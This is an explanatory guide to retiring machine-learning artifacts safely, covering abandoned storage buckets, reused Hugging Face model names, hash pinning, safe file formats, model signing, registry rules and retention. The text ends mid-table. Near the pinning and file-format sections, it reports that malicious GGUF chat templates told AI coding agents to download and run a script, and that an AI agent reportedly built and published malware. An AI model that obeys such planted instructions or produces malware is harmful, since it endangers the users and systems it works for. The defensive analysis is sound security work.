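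After a customer deletes a storage account on Microsoft's Azure, other organisations can't take its name for several days, which limits the problem. In its tests, Unit 42 could redirect data only to another part of the same organisation's cloud. Microsoft responded by referring customers to its existing advice on web addresses that point to deleted services. A delay of a few days would not have helped with references as old as those watchTowr found.

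The buckets most at risk are therefore those that a company deleted before these changes and that some program still refers to. *How to combat bucket squatting in five steps* (Amir and Mulugeta, 2025) recommends keeping a list of deleted buckets. The furniture company could use such a list to reclaim any name that is still free by creating an empty bucket with that name.

### Is an empty bucket worth keeping?

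AWS, Google and the smaller storage company Wasabi all recommend emptying an unwanted bucket and keeping it. An empty bucket takes up no storage, so the remaining costs are mostly for requests and logging. watchTowr's bill was a little over $400 for 150 buckets over two months, or about $1.35 per bucket per month ($16 a year). This is a high estimate because it includes heavy traffic and many log searches.

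Suppose a stranger who took over a bucket would cause $50,000 of damage. Keeping the bucket is worth $16 a year if the yearly chance of a takeover is more than about one in 3,000 (16 ÷ 50,000). Nobody has measured the real chance, and it could well be lower for a bucket that only one private script ever used. For a bucket that appears in public documentation or other people's code, the risk would be hard to justify to save $16.

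Keeping the empty bucket is more of an administrative problem than a financial one. Somebody has to own it, or it becomes another orphan that a future administrator may delete because it looks useless. A label such as "keep: old name still in use" would help. The account that holds the bucket also has to stay open, which is inconvenient if the company wants to close that account or leave the provider.

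If the contractor's notebook contains the name of the checkpoint bucket and sits in a public fork that the company can't edit, the team should empty the bucket, block all access and keep it so that nobody else can take its name. The team can safely delete a bucket if it has found and removed every reference to the name, or if the bucket has one of the new account-specific names, which nobody else can take.

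### Detecting requests to a retired bucket

If the team keeps the empty bucket, it can turn on access logging and see requests from any machine, including customers' machines. Some requests will come from scanners that guess names. A request for the exact name of an old checkpoint file is much better evidence that a program still depends on the bucket.

After a company deletes a bucket, it can monitor only the requests for that bucket that come from its own network. *AWS S3 Bucket Security Monitoring*, from the log-search software company Splunk, describes a method for doing this. The method first records which buckets were public before their owners deleted them. It then searches for those names in the company's *DNS* queries, which computers use to look up internet addresses, and in the logs of its *web proxy*, a server that passes on employees' web requests.

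DNS queries don't always show which bucket was requested. An S3 address can have the bucket's name at the start of the domain or after the domain, and in the second form the query shows only Amazon's general address. Many of the log entries watchTowr published use the second form. A web proxy can see the whole address, but often only if the company has set it up to inspect encrypted traffic. Neither source covers requests from customers, contractors or a cloud server that doesn't use the company's network.

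The company can also make its own programs reject a bucket that now belongs to someone else. Since 2020, AWS has let a program specify the bucket's expected owner account, and the request fails if the owner is different. With this check, finance's yearly job would stop with an error in January instead of loading a stranger's model. The program making the request has to include the check, so it doesn't protect a customer who clicks an old download link.

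## Retiring model names, and pinning the models you depend on

If the furniture company closes its Hugging Face account when it retires Returns-1, a stranger can take the name of its public model, much as they could take the name of a deleted bucket. The company can prevent this by keeping the name. It has no control over the names of other people's models that it uses, so it needs different precautions for those.

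### How a program finds a model by name

Suppose the company's account is called SofaCo and its small public model is SofaCo/returns-small. A developer who wants to use the model puts that name in their code. When the program runs, it looks up the name on Hugging Face and downloads the latest version of the files.

*Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) explains that no two accounts can share a name, but that a name becomes available again once its owner deletes the account. Anyone can then register it and create a model with the old model's name. What users notice depends on what the owner did before deleting the account.

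If SofaCo deletes its account with the model still in it, programs that request the model stop working, and somebody will probably look into it. If a stranger then registers the name and uploads a model, the programs start working again, and a busy engineer might assume the problem has gone away.

If a larger retailer, HomeGroup, buys the company, it might transfer the model to HomeGroup/returns-small. Hugging Face then redirects requests from the old name to the new one. The old code keeps working, so nobody has a reason to change it. But if HomeGroup later deletes the SofaCo account, a stranger can register the name and create a new returns-small, and Hugging Face will deliver the stranger's model instead of following the redirect.

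| | Account deleted | Model transferred, then old account deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Response to a request | Error (code 404) | Redirect to the new name (code 307) |
| What users notice | The program stops | Nothing |
| Response after a stranger takes the name | The stranger's model | The stranger's model |
| Warning sign beforehand | The author's page is gone | The request leads to a different author, and the old author's page is gone |

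The transfer, which looks like the more careful way to leave, is more dangerous if the old account then disappears, because users never get an error that would make them check the name.

GitHub's redirects have a similar weakness. GitHub's *Renaming a repository* warns owners not to reuse a renamed repository's old name, because the redirect would stop working. GitHub doesn't redirect requests for *actions*, which are reusable steps that run inside other people's build systems. If an action's repository is renamed, any job that uses the old name fails with an error, which is inconvenient but forces the job's owner to look up the new name.

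### Unit 42's tests on Google and Microsoft

Saraf and Balassiano of Unit 42 wanted to know whether abandoned names had reached the model catalogues of the large cloud companies. Customers of Google's Vertex AI can pick a Hugging Face model from a list and deploy it in a few steps. A green check mark means Google has verified that the model can be deployed.

The researchers checked whether each listed model's author still had a Hugging Face account. Several models still had the check mark although their authors had deleted their accounts. The researchers registered one of these account names and uploaded a model with the same name as the original, built to run their own code. When Vertex AI deployed the model, the code ran and gave them access to the container that hosted it. The container was dedicated to that deployment and had limited access to the rest of Google's cloud.

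They repeated the test on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, where they also found several models with missing authors. Their code ran with the same permissions as the customer's endpoint, so the damage from a real attack would depend on how much access the customer had given that endpoint. The researchers removed their code from the models after both tests.

Kaggle, a Google-owned site for data scientists, also listed several models whose names anyone could register. Someone who finds a model in one of these catalogues may not know that it comes from Hugging Face.

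The researchers also searched GitHub for code that downloads models from Hugging Face, extracted the model names and checked each model's author. Thousands of repositories, some well known, used names that a stranger could register. Such names also appeared in documentation, default settings and example notebooks, so some may never cause a download.

The tests leave little doubt that the takeover worked on both clouds, but its scale is less clear. The study doesn't give an exact number of affected models in any catalogue, or report how many outsiders requested the models while the researchers held the names. By comparison, watchTowr's experiment with abandoned buckets counted millions of real requests.

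Unit 42 reported the problem to Google in February 2025, seven months before publishing. Google now scans daily for orphaned models and marks them "verification unsuccessful", which prevents customers from deploying them. If the scan checks only whether the author exists, it could miss a stranger who registers the name between scans. Recording the exact version that Google verified would fix this.

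The study names no fix by Microsoft or Hugging Face, and neither does SecurityWeek's *AI Supply Chain Attack Method Demonstrated Against Google, Microsoft Products*.

### Can a stranger still take a deleted name?

Someone else can probably reuse an abandoned model name, since the Ghost Token attack that Gu and colleagues described in 2026 depends on such reuse. They suggest following GitHub's policy, but it restricts only the reuse of high-impact names. A similar rule would protect famous models but might not protect a furniture company's.

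An unused account is safer than a deleted one. *Claiming inactive username*, an undated reply on Hugging Face's forum to a user who wanted a dormant name, says that the platform neither removes inactive accounts nor transfers their names. However, Hugging Face does sometimes reassign names by hand. Kastner (2025) reported in *Anyone know who as claimed the Debian organization on HF?* that Hugging Face had transferred the Debian name to Debian, a volunteer operating system project, at the project's request. A publisher that has lost its name to someone else can therefore at least ask for it back.

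Neither Unit 42 nor Gu and colleagues report a real attack through a re-registered model name. Attackers have so far succeeded with a simpler method, uploading a fake under a new account. Antipov (2026) reports in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* that fakes were widespread on Hugging Face. People who thought they were running Qwen2, a well-known open model, were mining cryptocurrency for someone else, and one of the most popular fakes contained no neural network.

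A fake model works only if somebody chooses it, whereas a re-registered name reaches programs whose developers chose the original model years ago and no longer think about it. If whoever re-registered the name uploads a working copy of the original with something malicious added, users may not notice, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried.

### Two app names, one web address

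Demo apps have a related problem that keeping the account open doesn't solve. Hugging Face makes each app's web address from the account name and the app name, joined by a hyphen, so the address for SofaCo/returns-demo begins "sofaco-returns-demo". Account names can also contain hyphens, so an app called "demo" in an account called "sofaco-returns" would have the same address.

While both apps exist, Hugging Face avoids the conflict by adding random characters to the newer app's address. But if SofaCo deletes its app first, the owner of the other account can create "demo" and get the plain address.

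This matters because Hugging Face lets other websites embed an app in their pages. If a furniture blog had embedded the returns demo, its readers would now see the stranger's app, served from a Hugging Face address, inside a site they trust, even though the blog's owner had changed nothing.

Gu and colleagues measured how common the conditions for this attack are. Nearly half of the 938,602 Hugging Face apps they collected had a hyphen in their names. For 99.8% of those, at least one account name that would produce the same address was available to register. Owners also delete apps often, removing 5,069 in 30 days in the spring of 2025.

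Far fewer apps are embedded in other websites. Using a search engine for web-page code, the researchers found 152 websites that embedded apps, and nine of them (about 6%) still embedded a deleted app whose address a stranger could claim. The true number is higher, because no search engine covers every page, but the result suggests that most deletions are harmless. The researchers reached eight of the nine sites. Their study doesn't say whether Hugging Face has fixed this particular flaw.

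The furniture company has two demo apps to retire. The safest choice is to replace each with a plain page saying the demo has closed, and to keep that page online. This stops the old code from running without giving up the address. If the company has to delete an app, it can first register the other account names that lead to the same address. An address with two hyphens, such as "sofaco-returns-demo", can be split into account and app in two ways, so there is only one other name to register, compared with four for an address with five hyphens.

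### Closing a model without freeing its name

A publisher can retire a model in this order:

1. *Keep the account.* Somebody at the company has to own it, and its email address has to keep working. If the address uses an internet domain that the company later gives up, the domain's next owner may be able to reset the account's password.
2. *Leave a notice on the model card.* The notice should give the date of retirement, the reason, a replacement if there is one, and the hash of the last good version. Users who want to keep the old model can then check their copies.
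3. *Decide what happens to the files.* A harmless model can stay public. If its weights might reveal customers' letters, the company should remove them from the repository's history as well as from the current version.
4. *Transfer the model if another organisation is taking it over*, and ask users to switch to the new name.
5. *Keep the old account after the transfer*, even if it is empty, because the redirect works only as long as nobody else has the name.

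Making the repository private is a quick alternative to the third step. Hugging Face's *Repository Settings* says that outsiders who visit a private repository get a "not found" error. To a program this looks the same as a deletion, but the company still holds the name. However, users can't see the notice either.

According to the same guide, a user can move a repository to an organisation only if they belong to it and have write permission there. Moving a repository between two organisations requires administrator rights in the first and at least write permission in the second. A user can't transfer a repository directly to another user without asking Hugging Face for help.

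These limits affect the order of steps when an engineer leaves a company. Two of the forty items in the furniture company's inventory are repositories in personal accounts. An owner who is about to leave should transfer the repository before an administrator removes them from the company's Hugging Face organisation. Once removed, they no longer have the rights to transfer it, and the company would have to ask them to rejoin.

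If the company has already deleted its account, it should try to register the account name again at once. It can then publish an empty model with a notice under each old model name.

### Listing the models a program depends on

For a company that uses outside models, the work starts with a list of every one its programs load. A program's dependency file usually lists the ordinary software packages it needs, but often not the models. *Software Dependencies 2.0* (2025) examined 401 open-source applications that use pre-trained models, each with at least 100 stars on GitHub, as they stood in February 2024. In 236 (58.9%), the models' names appeared only in the source code, while 85 (21.2%) named every model in their documentation or settings files.

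The company therefore has to search its code, including the defaults that programs use when nobody specifies a model. Saraf and Balassiano recommend searching comments and built-in documentation too, since people copy examples from them. Some programs get the name from a settings file or from whoever starts them. The team can find many of these programs by checking which models the company's machines have downloaded and saved.

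It then requests each model by its listed name. If the request leads straight to the expected author, the name is fine for now. If it leads to a different author, the team should confirm that the transfer was genuine and change the code to the new name. If the author no longer exists, the team should remove the reference or replace it with a copy it trusts, even if nobody runs the program anymore, because someone may run it again after the name has a new owner.

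Few projects protect themselves by pinning. In *Software Dependencies 2.0*, only 47 of the 401 applications (12%) specified a version of any model. Fewer still were fully protected, because the 47 include projects that used a tag, a readable label such as "v1.0". A repository's owner can move a tag to different files, and a stranger who takes over the name can create a tag with the same label. The data is almost three years old, so practice may have improved.

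### What a commit hash guarantees

With SHA-256, a common hash function, the hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. Changing one letter produces an unrelated hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with a chosen hash.

Every saved version of a Git repository has a *commit hash* that depends on all the files in that version. A developer can pin a model by adding this hash to the line of code that loads it. A stranger who takes over the model's name could match the hash only by uploading exactly the original files, which would do no harm.

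Suppose four teams at other companies use SofaCo/returns-small. The first uses only the name, the second adds the tag "v1", the third adds a commit hash, and the fourth loads its own internal copy. Only the fourth team has the model saved on its machines.

| Event | Name only | Name and tag | Name and commit hash | Internal copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SofaCo uploads a corrected version | Corrected version | Original, unless SofaCo moves the tag | Original | Original |
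| SofaCo deletes its account | Error | Error | Error | Original |
| A stranger takes the name and creates a "v1" | Stranger's model | Stranger's model | Error | Original |

The commit hash stops the third team's program from loading the stranger's model, but the program, which customers rely on, still stops working when SofaCo leaves. The internal copy avoids that outage. At two cents per gigabyte, a 14-gigabyte model costs about 28 cents a month to store. The copy also needs an owner and a note of where it came from, or it will become another orphaned artifact.

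The pin has to cover everything the program downloads. Many programs load the tokenizer and the weights on separate lines, and a hash on one doesn't pin the other. A model's configuration can refer to code in another repository, which needs its own hash. An adapter's settings file usually identifies its base model by name, so a program may load a pinned adapter and then download whatever that name currently points to.

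### A pinned model can still be malicious

A matching hash means that the files haven't changed since somebody chose them. It doesn't mean that they were safe at the time.

An attack from November 2026 shows both the value of pinning and its limits. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) describes five malicious models that security researchers at malspark found when they scanned 3.27 million public repositories. Users had downloaded them 2,428 times by 27 November. Two of the models had a program hidden at the end of the model file that gives an attacker remote control of a Windows computer. At first nothing started this program, but on 26 November the attacker uploaded an update that made the model begin each reply with a command to unpack and run it.

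A user who had pinned the earlier version wouldn't have received the update containing the trigger. But the hidden program would still have been on their computer, in a file whose hash matched. A user who first pinned the model on 27 November would have pinned the trigger as well.

Before pinning a model, the team should therefore check who published it, scan its files and try it on a machine that has no access to company data or keys. These checks won't catch everything. In this case, the model would have behaved normally in a test before 26 November.

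Pinning also delays fixes. If SofaCo discovers that its model was trained on a customer's phone number and uploads a corrected version, users who pinned the faulty version keep it until they change the hash. A team that pins a model has to follow the publisher's announcements and compare the files before it updates. This takes time, but automatic updates would give anyone who takes over the publisher's account immediate access to the team's programs.

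### File formats that can't run code

Just loading a model in an older format can run code. Many developers save models with *pickle*, a Python tool that stores a program's objects together with instructions for rebuilding them. These instructions can include any command, and the computer runs them when someone loads the file. Scanners look for dangerous instructions, but the blog Hive Security describes real malicious models that Hugging Face's pickle scanner missed because the files were in an unexpected format.

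The *safetensors* format stores only a model's numerical weights and their layout, so there is no code to run. Many major models are available in it. If a company loads a model only from safetensors files, a stranger who took over the model's name couldn't use the weights to run code.

The other files in the repository can still be dangerous. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports on fake models that an ARTEX agent published on 24 November. Their configuration files pointed to the attacker's Python code. If a user had turned on the setting that allows custom model code, the attacker's code ran before the program read any weights. One of the models had no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning for it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog, the security company that discovered the campaign, found no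 sign of a real victim.

That setting should therefore stay off unless somebody has read the code and pinned its version. Some good models need the setting, and running them on an isolated machine limits the damage the code can do.

The five models that malspark found used another format, GGUF, which is popular for running models on personal computers. The attackers put their instructions in the *chat template*, a small script that a GGUF file can include to prepare each prompt for the model. In three of the models, the instructions were for AI coding agents to download and run a script. The attack relied on the agent's permissions, so a safer format for the weights wouldn't have prevented it.

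No file format protects against harmful behavior trained into a model. A stranger could train returns-small to approve every refund request that contains a certain phrase, then publish it as ordinary safetensors files.

### Model signing in 2026

A hash shows whether a file has changed, and a signature also shows who issued it. Signatures are more useful for updates because a user can accept a new version from the same publisher without getting its hash separately.

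*Sentry* (2025) describes how this works in Sigstore, a widely used signing system. The publisher's software computes a hash of the content and signs it. A public log records the signature so others can see what the publisher has signed. The user's software recomputes the hash and checks it against the signature. For models, the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, has defined a format called OpenSSF Model Signing that covers the hashes of all the files in a model's folder.

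If the furniture company signed its public model, a stranger who took over the SofaCo name couldn't produce the company's signature. But they could sign the malicious model with their own key, and that signature would also be valid. The user's program therefore has to check that the company signed the model, not just that the signature is valid.

Signing used to be very rare. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse in the Hugging Face* (Jiang, Synovic and colleagues, 2023) found signed commits in only 132 of 63,182 model repositories (0.21%) from August 2022. Only 199 of 6,243 organisations (3.19%) had proved to Hugging Face that they controlled the internet domain they claimed. The 0.21% figure isn't a good baseline for today's signatures, because a signed commit records who made a change in Git, while the newer format covers a finished model.

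Large publishers have since started to sign their models. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that NVIDIA signs the models in its own catalogue in the OpenSSF format. Signatures only give protection if someone checks them, and checking them when a server downloads a model is still a manual step. Red Hat distributes a tool that can do it automatically on Kubernetes before the model starts, but an administrator has to install it and label the services it should protect.

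Large models also take a while to check. A processor that hashes one gigabyte per second needs 14 seconds for a 14-gigabyte model and nearly 17 minutes for a one-terabyte model. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) proposes running these checks on graphics processors. It also notes that every change to a model requires a new hash and a new signature, so a company that fine-tunes a signed model has to sign the result itself.

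Many publishers sign only some of a model's files. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) tested an attack that changes the templates and settings around a model but not the signed weights, so the signature remained valid. Signing the whole release and checking it when the model runs would have stopped the attack, but according to the study, this is rare on open model registries, where people treat templates as freely editable.

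A further gap affects people who run models on their own computers. They usually use a *quantized* copy, which stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory. Someone other than the original publisher often makes this copy, and the publisher's signature doesn't cover it. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined whether an outsider could check such a copy by repeating the conversion and comparing the results. The study covered the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, two of which contained no weights.

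None of the other 198 recorded enough information to repeat the conversion exactly, partly because the GGUF format has no field for details of the computer and software that did the conversion. Those details matter because small differences in how machines round numbers change the resulting file. By comparison, Debian's tests can rebuild over 96% of its software packages byte for byte.

Liu and Tsai chose four repositories with unusually good documentation and tried to reproduce eight files. Using only the published information, they couldn't reproduce any of the files in the most common 4-bit format. After they worked out two missing settings, seven of the eight files matched exactly on one common type of processor, and five on another. Publishers could therefore let others check many of these files by recording a few more details.

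The maker of a quantized copy could also sign it, but the signature would prove only who made the copy, not that the maker left the weights untampered during the conversion. A company that needs a small model for important work can avoid this problem by downloading the signed original, checking the signature and doing the conversion itself. It can then store the result as its internal copy and pin that.

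## Keeping registries clean: owners, expiry dates and routine checks

The furniture company has dealt with what Returns-1 left behind, but Returns-2 is already producing its own checkpoints, keys and names. Without new habits, the company will need another clean-up of the same size when it retires that model. Five rules, applied from the day somebody creates an artifact, would prevent most of that work.

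| Rule | Who acts, and when | How it fails | How the failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every artifact has a named owner and a deputy | The creator names both, and a script compares the names with the staff list every week | The owner has left, or is a shared mailbox that nobody reads | Nobody answers a test message |
| Every artifact has an expiry date from the start | The creator sets the date, and the owner makes a new decision when it arrives | Owners renew everything without looking | Nearly all renewals are for the longest period allowed |
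| Quarantine comes before deletion | The registry's administrator reviews the quarantine every week | Nobody empties it | Items are past their deletion date |
| A program checks every upload | The program runs each time, and the security team tests it monthly | People bypass it, or it misses an ordinary password | A later scan finds a key in a file that passed |
| Departures trigger a handover | The manager acts before a person leaves or a project closes | Nobody tells the manager about a contractor or a closed project | A log shows a leaver's key in use after their last day |

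### Owners and expiry dates

Suppose 15% of the staff leave each year and nobody updates the registry. After two years, the owner of 28% of single-owner models will have left (1 − 0.85²). If each model also has a deputy, both people will have left for about 8% of models (0.28²), provided they leave independently. Colleagues often leave together when a company closes their team, so the deputy should come from another team, ideally one that uses the model. For the checkpoint behind the finance department's January estimate, someone in finance would be a good choice.

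Credentials need fuller registry entries than files do. Kenney and colleagues recommend recording each credential's owner, permissions, expiry date and replacement procedure, along with the sensitivity of the data it opens. Someone who has to revoke a credential urgently then doesn't have to work out these details first.

When a file reaches its expiry date, its owner should have to decide whether to keep it, because automatic deletion could destroy something that a yearly job needs. When a key reaches its expiry date, the issuer should stop accepting it automatically, because leaked keys often keep working for years and nobody may remember to revoke them. Occasionally a key will expire while a program still needs it, causing an outage, but warning the owner and deputy a month and a week beforehand should prevent most of these outages.

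A shorter expiry period also creates more review work. In a registry of 200 models, a 90-day limit produces about 16 reviews a week, which take 2 hours 40 minutes at ten minutes each. A one-year limit produces about four, which take 40 minutes. People who face 16 reviews a week will probably start approving them unread. The company could use 90 days for experiments, which mostly need no renewal, and a year for models in service.

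A one-year cap on renewals would have prevented the 30-year extension of Microsoft's storage link. The renewal form can also include a field for the name of a program or person that uses the item, so the administrator can check that name against the read log.

### Quarantine and upload checks

Nobody can use an item in *quarantine*, but the team can still restore it. Thirty days is enough for most items, and the company reserves their names during that time. Anyone who asks for an item back becomes its owner and sets a new expiry date. Keys that outsiders may have seen should skip quarantine, since every extra day gives a thief more time.

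The upload check should run on the developer's computer, where it gives quick feedback, and again in the registry, because the developer can switch off the local check. It should reject recognised keys, file formats that can run code, and any artifact without an owner or expiry date. Once a month, the security team can try to upload a harmless fake key to see whether the check stops it.

No such program can tell whether a model has memorized customers' letters, so the person who uploads the model has to state what data went into it. The registry can then set access accordingly. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from American, Australian, New Zealand and British agencies, recommends that an AI system's output generally have the same classification as its input. Applying this rule to embeddings and fine-tuned weights as well would give them the same protection as the letters,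 which the extraction and inversion experiments suggest they need.

### When people leave and projects close

Human resources usually knows an employee's last day, purchasing knows when a contractor's contract ends, and finance knows when a project's budget closes. A company that connects its handover procedure only to human resources will miss departing contractors and closed projects. Closed projects are especially easy to miss because the engineers move to other work and their accounts stay active.

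The handover covers personal accounts and *non-human identities*, which are the accounts and credentials that programs use. Kratikal, a security company, advises reviewing every non-human identity linked to the person leaving, then shutting it down or transferring it to somebody else. If a job still runs under the leaver's account, the transfer has to come first, because closing the account would stop the job.

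Some keys the leaver could read won't appear on their list. Identra's *What is the OWASP Non-Human Identity Top 10?* describes people borrowing a program's credentials for manual tasks, which makes it impossible to tell from a log who did what. The company should replace any shared key the leaver could read, even if it belongs to a program.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Decommissioning Orphaned and Stale Non Human Identities* cites a breach at the internet company Cloudflare, where the intruder got in through identities that the company should already have retired. Cloudflare had replaced thousands of credentials after an earlier breach at a supplier, but left out a few that it wrongly believed were unused. If a company believes a key is unused, it has good reason to revoke it rather than leave it active.

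### What the official guidance asks for

None of the main guidance documents binds a private company like this one. *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), a notice about the joint data guidance from the American cybersecurity agency CISA, only encourages federal agencies, defence contractors and critical infrastructure operators to review that guidance. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, which agencies from eight countries issued in March 2026, leaves each organisation to set its own priorities.

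The American standards institute, NIST, is adapting its general catalogue of security controls to AI in a series of *overlays*. NIST says organisations can use "as many – or as few" of the suggestions as they like. The most detailed piece so far is an outline of the overlay for predictive AI, which NIST (2026) released for discussion in January.

OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of software security risks, published a list of the top ten risks for non-human identities in January 2025. Aembit, an identity-security company, calls the list an awareness document in *OWASP’s Top Security Risks for Non-Human Identities and How to Address Them*.

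| Guidance | Status | Most useful advice for a registry | Advice on retirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA, data security | Advice | Classify data, control access and record changes | Erase drives securely before reusing or discarding them |
| NCSC-NZ, supply chain | Advice | Keep a registry of approved model versions and put security terms in contracts | None |
| NIST, overlay outline | Voluntary draft | Give each training pipeline or service its own identity, with access only to the artifacts it needs | None, since it covers training, deployment and maintenance |
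| OWASP, non-human identities | Awareness list | Avoid long-lived secrets and shared identities | Remove identities that nobody needs, the first of its ten risks |
| MITRE ATLAS, mitigations | Reference catalogue | Control access to stored models and encrypt sensitive files | Decommission unneeded AI agents |

The advice on retirement covers credentials, agents and physical drives, but not the most common leftover, a checkpoint in a cloud storage bucket. A cloud customer can't overwrite the provider's drives, but if it controls the encryption key, it can use cryptographic erasure, one of the three methods the NSA lists.

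The registry in the NCSC-NZ advice lists the model versions that somebody has verified, tested and approved. A small addition, an end date for each approval, would fill part of the gap by showing which versions are due for retirement. The guidance also recommends contract terms on audit rights and on whether a supplier may train on the customer's data. A company could add a term requiring the supplier to return or delete the company's artifacts when the contract ends, which would help with folders like the one the contractor kept.

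Using separate identities, as NIST suggests, would make retirement much easier. If Returns-1 and the finance job had used separate storage keys, the team could have revoked one without looking for other users.

The outline does not mention retirement, but it assumes that the organisation already applies NIST's general controls at the moderate level, which cover inventories, unused accounts and departing staff. US federal agencies have to follow these controls, so several of the five rules are requirements for them. Private companies have to follow those rules only if a contract or a regulator requires it.

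NIST's AI guidance is also unfinished. In the outline, NIST promised a full draft of the first overlay by the third quarter of the 2026 fiscal year (April to June). As of 20 October, the project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, still lists only the outline and an earlier concept paper. NIST renamed the page because an executive order directed agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", so a search for the old abbreviation, COSAiS, may miss newer documents. NIST plans to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources.

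NIST's broader *Cyber AI Profile*, which covers AI and cybersecurity, is at a similar stage, with its status listed as "Reviewing Comments". According to the accounting firm KPMG, the draft proposes separate identities and credentials for AI systems, much as the overlay does.

### What a company has to keep

Companies have to keep some material after its project ends, which complicates any rule about deletion. NSA lists secure deletion and compliance with regulations together, under the last stage of an AI system's life, but a regulation may require a company to keep material it would like to delete. In the same guidance, NSA recommends an *append-only* database, where nobody can change or remove an entry, if feasible, but acknowledges that there "may be a need to delete older material".

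The conflict shrinks once the team asks what each reason for keeping things actually requires.

*Reproducibility* may require keeping the weights. Retraining with the same data and settings often gives slightly different results, because computers can round numbers and order calculations differently. Someone who wants the old model's exact answers needs its final weights, configuration and tokenizer, but not the other checkpoints or the optimizer states. Storing only the needed files for Returns-1 would cost about $34 over ten years.

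Audits mostly require records. An auditor may ask which version served customers on a given day, who approved it and how it performed in tests. The records needed to answer these questions, such as a hash, dates and test results, fit in a few megabytes.

*Litigation* can require a company to keep almost anything. In the United States, a company that expects a lawsuit generally has to preserve relevant evidence. Its lawyers issue a *legal hold*, an instruction to staff that overrides normal deletion dates. If a customer claims that Returns-1 promised a refund for a collapsed cot, the hold might cover the request log, the version that wrote the letter and its settings. The program that deletes expired artifacts has to check for holds first. Somebody also has to lift the hold when the case ends, or it will keep protecting orphaned files from deletion.

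Once the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, a provider will have to keep the technical documentation for ten years after putting the system on the market, and the system's automatic logs for at least six months. These rules cover systems that screen job applicants, for example, but probably not a model that drafts letters about returned sofas. The documentation describes the model's design, training data and tests, but doesn't have to include the weights. Authorities can request access to the training data, so a provider that deletes it early may have trouble answering them.

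The EU's data protection regulation, by contrast, generally forbids a company to keep personal data for longer than its purpose requires. KPMG notes that the draft NIST profile calls for organisations to understand the requirements attached to data, such as consent and use agreements. The furniture company can often meet both needs by keeping a description of the letters (their dates, number and source) and deleting the letters themselves. The fine-tuned weights are harder to deal with because they may still contain passages from the letters, and the company may need a lawyer to decide what to do with them.

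None of these reasons requires a working key. Even if a leaked key is evidence in a case, the useful facts are its identifier, its permissions, and the dates it was created, exposed and revoked.

### Sealed archives

Weights and data that must survive can go into a *sealed archive*, an encrypted copy that no program uses and that people can open only through a recorded procedure. The team prepares one as follows:

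1. *Choose the contents.* These are normally the final weights, configuration, tokenizer, test results and, if the law allows, the training data.
2. *Search them for keys and remove any.* This has to happen first because many archives don't allow later changes.
3. *Record a hash of every file*, and keep the list outside the archive as well.
4. *Encrypt the archive with its own key*, so that destroying the key later affects nothing else.
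5. *Store it in a separate account* that has no public access and no connection to running services.
6. *Require two people to open it*, and send an alert whenever they do.
7. *Record the owner, the reason for keeping it and the destruction date.*

The company should avoid handing the archive to an outsider who keeps no logs. MITRE points out that a victim has some information about who accessed its artifacts if they were stored on infrastructure it controls.

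Some cloud services can prevent anyone, even an administrator, from deleting data until a chosen date. This protects evidence from an intruder or a dishonest employee, but it also prevents the company from deleting a customer's letter on request. Destroying the encryption key would make the data unreadable despite the block, so the key needs the same two-person protection as the archive.

Archives can also become unusable without anyone noticing. Once a year, the owner should restore one on an isolated machine, compare the hashes and run the model. A program from 2026 may not run on a computer from 2036, so if the company must be able to run a model, it should archive the container image too. The owner should search every layer of the image for keys before archiving it.

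### How well the rules work

Upload blocking has the best evidence, since the leak rate for recognised keys on GitHub roughly halved around the time blocking became the default. However, GitHub introduced it for all public repositories at nearly the same time, so there is no comparable group without blocking to show how much of the drop it caused.

Total counts of leaked keys are much less helpful. According to Aembit, GitGuardian's count of nearly 29 million for 2025 was 34% higher than the year before. But Kenney and colleagues cite GitGuardian's earlier figure of 23.8 million for 2024, which would make the increase about 22%. GitGuardian may have recounted 2024 with a newer detector. Kenney and colleagues warn that such counts depend on what the detector recognises and how it treats duplicates, so a rising total doesn't show that blocking has failed.

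The evidence that expiry dates help is indirect. In December 2025 the package store npm cancelled its older type of token, which never expired. This may be partly why almost none of the leaked npm tokens in Truffle Security's scan still worked, but npm's automatic revocation could also explain it. The scan also doesn't compare keys that had expiry dates with similar keys that didn't.

No comparable measurement exists for named owners, deputies, quarantine or departure procedures. The case for them rests on reasoning and single incidents such as Cloudflare's. A company with many projects could produce better evidence by introducing default expiry in a random half of them and counting the stale keys in both halves a year later.

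### A one-page acceptance test

Someone outside the clean-up team should run this test after a clean-up and once a year after that.

1. *Inventory:* Every bucket, server and registry on the detailed cloud bill is in the inventory.
2. *Owners:* Every owner and deputy answers a message within five working days.
3. *Contents:* In a random sample of 60 items, the files match their descriptions.
4. *Expiry:* Every item has a date, and none is more than 13 months away, except in sealed archives.
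5. *Public reach:* From outside the company and without a login, only items that somebody has approved for publication will open.
6. *Revocation:* Issuers refuse the keys that the team reported as revoked, and accept a current key sent the same way.
7. *Uploads:* The registry rejects an artifact that contains a fake key.
8. *Departures:* The last five leavers, contractors and closed projects have no working keys and own nothing in the registry.
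9. *Deletion:* Every deleted item has a record of its remaining copies and of who holds its name.
10. *Archives:* One sealed archive opens only with two people, triggers an alert and matches its hashes.

If the fifth, sixth or eighth check fails, somebody should fix the problem the same day. Any other failure needs an owner and a deadline.

The sample of 60 is larger than many auditors would choose. If a registry has 200 models and ten wrong descriptions, a random sample of 20 would miss all ten about 34% of the time, while a sample of 60 would miss them all about 3% of the time.

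### Five measures for 200 models

Between yearly tests, a team can track a few numbers to see whether the routine is working. The figures below are for an invented company with 200 registered models and 120 working keys.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
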